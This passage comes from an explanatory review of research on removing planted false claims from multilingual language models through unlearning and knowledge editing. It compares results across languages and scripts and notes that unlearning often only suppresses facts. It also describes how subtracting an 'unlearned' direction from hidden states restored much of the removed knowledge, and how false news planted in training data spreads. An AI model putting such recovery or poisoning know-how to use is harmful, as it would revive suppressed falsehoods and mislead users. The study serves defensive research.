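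Unlearning in the source language cut accuracy from 77% to 30% in Chinese and from 30% to 7% in Hausa, so some of the 84% drop in false answers in low-resource languages may be due to a loss of ability. The combined method left these scores almost unchanged, which makes its success much more convincing. The comparison is imperfect because the false answers and the test scores come from different versions of the model.

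The design of the experiment may explain part of the damage. Lu and Koehn describe translating only the text to forget, so the text to keep apparently stayed in English. If all the text to forget is in Hausa and all the text to keep is in English, training can improve its score by making all Hausa text improbable. In the combined method, half of the false articles are in English, and only their content distinguishes these from the real English articles. Lu and Koehn similarly suggest that combined unlearning acts on meaning more than on general features of a language.

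This can't be the whole explanation, because unlearning in English also lowered the Urdu score from 64% to 43%, even though the text to forget and the text to keep were both in English. A simple way to test the explanation would be to translate the text to keep too.

### Does the fact hide in other languages?

Lu and Koehn propose that the increases in false answers occur because unlearning removes a claim from one language through shortcuts that push it "behind language barriers", into parameters that serve other languages. If that were generally true, removing a fact in one language should often make it more common in others.

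Xiang and colleagues tested this more systematically with their imaginary authors. They taught each copy of Qwen2.5-7B about the authors in one of five languages, made it unlearn two of them in one of the five, and then asked about those two in all five. For the unlearning, they showed the model two replies to each question, the correct answer and a version of "I don't know", and trained it to prefer the second. The table gives the scores out of 100 for questions in the language in which the copy had learned about the authors.

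| Language of training | Before unlearning | After unlearning in the same language | After unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 |

Unlearning in English had no effect on the facts learned in Chinese but removed about half of those learned in German and Turkish. This agrees with Lu and Koehn's finding that unlearning in English alone is not enough. A shared script seems to help unlearning carry over between languages, since Turkish is unrelated to English but also uses the Latin alphabet.

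However, when Xiang and colleagues removed facts in one language, the facts did not turn up in others. Across all 125 combinations of training, unlearning and query language, no score rose by more than 6 points, and most of the small increases were within the margin of error. The method may have prevented larger increases because the text to keep was in the same language as the text to forget, and because the model learned what to say instead of the fact. By contrast, gradient ascent only teaches a model what not to write. Xiang and colleagues did not repeat the earlier trial that had produced the largest increases, which used 20 unrelated languages.

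The Turkish result also counts against the idea that the model stores a separate copy of each fact for each language. Before unlearning, the model trained in Turkish scored only 11 on English questions, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by 55 points. Unlearning in English must have changed something that the Turkish answers depended on.

A false claim can also become more common in answers to questions in one language without having spread to that language. Many of the news models' false answers were in the source language or in English, even when the question was in another language. If unlearning changes which language a model tends to reply in, the model could start repeating a claim that was already stored in its parameters.

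### Suppressed or erased?

Xiang and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers still represented the same question similarly across languages, and most of the change was in the late layers, where the model turns its answer into words. The hidden states also did not return to those of the original model, which had never been trained on the fictional authors. Both results suggest that unlearning mostly suppressed the answers and left the facts in place.

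They then tried to undo the suppression without any training. They made a second unlearned model, with different authors removed, and measured how its hidden states differed from those of the model before unlearning. The average difference gave a direction that represented "unlearned" in general. They subtracted this direction from the hidden states of the first unlearned model while it answered questions about its own missing authors. About 50% of the lost knowledge came back in Qwen and 90% in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Random directions had a much weaker effect. Although they calculated the unlearning direction from English questions alone, it also brought back some answers in the other four languages, particularly Chinese.

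These are best-case figures for someone trying to recover the facts, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention using the same questions they scored. The intervention also requires access to the model's internal computation, which the public has for open models but not for commercial chatbots.

Removed facts can return after further training too. According to Xiang and colleagues' review of earlier work, several studies restored them with brief additional training, or by giving the model the first words of the answer. Most of that work was in English or another single language, so it is unclear whether training in one language would bring back a fact in another. Developers train their models further after release, and if the false articles are still online, the model might learn the story again in its next update.

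Lu and Koehn did not report trying to recover the stories after applying their combined method. Its near-perfect results show that the models stopped giving the false answers to the test questions, but the results would be the same whether the stories were erased or only suppressed.

The experiments described so far also planted their facts late in training. Xiang and colleagues caution that unlearning may affect knowledge from pretraining differently.

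### Reaching languages nobody trained on

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, were among the first to report that unlearning in English has little effect on other languages. Their remedy, called LingTea, draws the text to forget from about ten languages at random. It also protects each language differently, by using the original model as a teacher for the text to keep:

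loss on the text to keep = κ × (difference from the teacher's predictions) + (1 − κ) × (ordinary loss)

κ is the average probability the teacher gives to the correct tokens. If κ is 0.8, the model mostly imitates the teacher, but at 0.2, as might happen in a language the teacher handles badly, the model mostly learns from the text itself.

The unlearning method LingTea was tested on models with up to 3 billion parameters. In the largest BLOOM model, accuracy on 32 true facts chosen for removal fell from 50.0% to 19.8% in English and from 24.4% to 6.3% in five other high-resource languages. Accuracy on other facts did not fall.

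Their second test, with sentences from a translation benchmark, is harder to interpret. Before unlearning, the same model correctly predicted 35.8% of the tokens in the English sentences it was supposed to forget and 36.6% in the English test sentences, so it had apparently not memorised the first group in particular. Unlearning lowered the first figure to 17.8%, whereas real forgetting would leave it at about 36%, the level for ordinary text. LingTea suppressed the sentences by making them unusually improbable, rather than removing something the model had learned.

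LingTea has done fairly well in later comparisons. In *μ²-Bench*, it came first on 58 of 84 measures in the languages used for unlearning and on 72 of 84 in other languages. But it was the only method in the comparison designed for several languages at once.

The broadest test so far covers 174 combinations of language and script. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught facts to three families of models in 27 languages, one language per model, and then removed some of the facts in the same language. They measured what was left by comparing the unlearned model with one trained without those facts:

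access left = (p after unlearning − p never trained) / (p before unlearning − p never trained)

where p is the average probability of the correct answer. For example, with invented numbers, if p was 0.60 before unlearning, 0.20 after it and 0.10 in the model that never saw the fact, the access left is 0.10/0.50, or 20%. They stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of the access in the language of unlearning, so that no method could look better just because it ran for longer and did more damage.

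One of the three methods, gradient difference, has essentially the same objective as Lu and Koehn's. It removed at least 90% of the access in 71% of the other languages, but an average of 26% remained in the worst language. The other two methods did so in only 30% and 18% of languages. Most of the difficult languages were low-resource, but Russian and Chinese were often among them.

Forgetting through gradient difference carried over to other languages better here than in Lu and Koehn's source-language trial, possibly because the method suppressed the facts too strongly. On average, it made the answers in other languages less probable than they were in the model that had never learned the facts.

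Unlearning can fail to carry over even between two scripts of the same language. Skow and colleagues used Hindi questions spelled in Latin letters to make a model unlearn a fact about an imaginary writer. The probability of the correct answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The probability after unlearning also varied with wording, from 0.827 for an English question beginning "Tell me" to 0.621 for one beginning "What is".

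In these experiments, unlearning a fabricated fact in every language did more damage to other facts and to the models' writing than unlearning it in fewer. Skow and colleagues therefore looked for the best three languages to unlearn in, using models that had learned the facts in six, much as a model might learn a rumour that has already spread. Even the best choice left between 20% and 46% of the models' access to the facts in the other three languages, depending on the model and the set of languages. Picking the three languages that worked best on their own did not reliably give the best set.

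The paper's own method, COVER, selects languages by comparing how similarly a model represents harmless text in each. Removal in the three languages it selected left 7.8% to 27.3% less access to the removed answers than removal in an average choice of three. The models still gave about a quarter of those answers in full, and about half at least in part, when asked in all six languages. On real news articles with human translations, the improvement over an average choice was at most 6.1%.

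The outlook for removing a fabrication published in several languages is much less hopeful than Lu and Koehn's results with their combined method suggest. Their models had learned each false story in a single language, and the method included that language. A fabrication published in six languages has six source languages, and a developer may have to make the model unlearn it in all of them.

### Finding the source language

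The combined method requires the developer to know which language the false story came from. To find out, Lu and Koehn suggest translating the false text into several languages and looking for a version with suspiciously low perplexity, which means the model predicts it suspiciously well. The Armenian version of the false articles had a perplexity of 1.09 in the model trained on Armenian fabrications, but 3.72 in the model trained on German ones. The German version had a perplexity of 1.21 in the German-trained model, compared with 2.21 in the unmodified model.

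This method requires someone to already have the false text. Lu and Koehn partly avoid this requirement by using the model's own false answers. When they translated the answers of the German-trained model, perplexity in German was 2.07, compared with 6.42 in the unmodified model. The next largest proportional drop was in English, from 10.91 to 6.00. A developer could therefore work without the original articles, but would still have to notice the claim and recognise it as false.

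The test's result also depends on the text used. With questions and answers about the planted claims, the test would have picked the wrong language for the German-trained model, because perplexity fell more in Armenian than in German. German and Armenian are the only two cases Lu and Koehn published in detail, and both comparisons require an uncontaminated model.

They add that the developer does not need to identify the language exactly, since unlearning also works with a mixture of languages that includes English and the right one. The developer could therefore guess, though including many guesses could again cause the damage that Skow and colleagues saw.

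### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing replaces a fact, whereas unlearning tries to remove it. One of the best-known editing methods, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes only one matrix in one layer. It adds a correction built from two lists of numbers, one that responds to the subject, such as France, and one that produces the new answer, such as Paris.

In the published version of their study, Lu and Koehn also tried ROME. According to Xiang and colleagues, ROME's effects transferred between languages in much the same way as those of gradient-based unlearning. So the uneven results across languages are probably not specific to gradient ascent.

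Researchers studying knowledge editing had found the same problem earlier. In *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) translated a set of English edits into Chinese, made the edits in one language and tested them in the other. The edited models behaved inconsistently.

*CLM-Bench* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. It treats an edit as an arrow that shows how far and in which direction the edit moves the model's numbers. The arrows for the same edit in two languages were almost at right angles, so correcting the fact in one language hardly moves the model towards the correction in the other. Editing in both languages together produced almost exactly the sum of the two separate arrows.

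This suggests that a developer would have to make a separate edit for each language. It is weaker evidence that the model stores the fact separately for each language, because two vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular unless something aligns them. An editing method may also force the same answer in a different way in each language without changing a representation of the fact that the languages share.

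Models may be able to learn to apply an edit made in one language to others. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) trains a model in two stages, first on examples of edits that should apply in another language and then to prefer the corrected answer in that language. This method outperformed earlier ones in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Editing suits a claim like "The capital of France is Marseille", where one wrong answer can be replaced with one right one. The museum story is harder to edit because it consists of several connected claims about a leaked report, hidden symbols and a public debate, and because the question of what the hidden messages were has no true answer.

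### Filtering, retraining and corrections

Retraining without the false text is the surest remedy but also the most expensive. Skow and colleagues use a model trained this way as their standard of success. A developer already planning to train a new model can leave the false articles out of its corpus at little extra cost, but users of the current model would have to wait for the new one.

Both retraining and filtering depend on finding the false text in every language. Since quality filters don't check for truth, someone would have to search for the particular claim, including versions that changed in translation. Deleting only the sentences that state the claim outright may not be enough, because doing so had a modest effect in the Persian experiment.

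A quicker option for a commercial chatbot is to block the claim in the model's output. Skow and colleagues point out that such guardrails offer little protection once people can download the parameters, because they can run the model without the guardrails.

A developer can add corrections without finding every copy of the falsehood. Indirect evidence suggests that how well they work depends on the ratio of true to false statements. In *Layer of Truth*, models rarely gave the planted answer when they saw nine true statements for every false one, but gave it much more often when the two were equally common.

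When Tian and Rizoiu corrected models that had learned false capitals, the correction worked far better in their game if the models had originally seen true and false statements together. Corrections that enter the training data along with the falsehood may therefore help more than later repairs.

The language of a correction should matter too. Models tend to favour the high-resource language when claims in two languages conflict, so an English correction might outweigh a false story in Turkmen for a reader in Denmark. It may do less for readers of Turkmen, so it would be safer to correct the story in Turkmen too.

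A correction could also fail if it changes only the figure and keeps a misleading phrase. In the bushfire experiment, passages with the correct number still led to false claims if they contained the phrase "arrests for arson".

Invented events are probably the hardest to correct, because accurate reporting has no reason to mention them. Lu and Koehn's models repeated most of the false claims in the source language, even though accurate articles outnumbered false ones by five to one. The accurate articles never mentioned the hidden messages. Articles denying the messages might work better, but the experiment did not include any.
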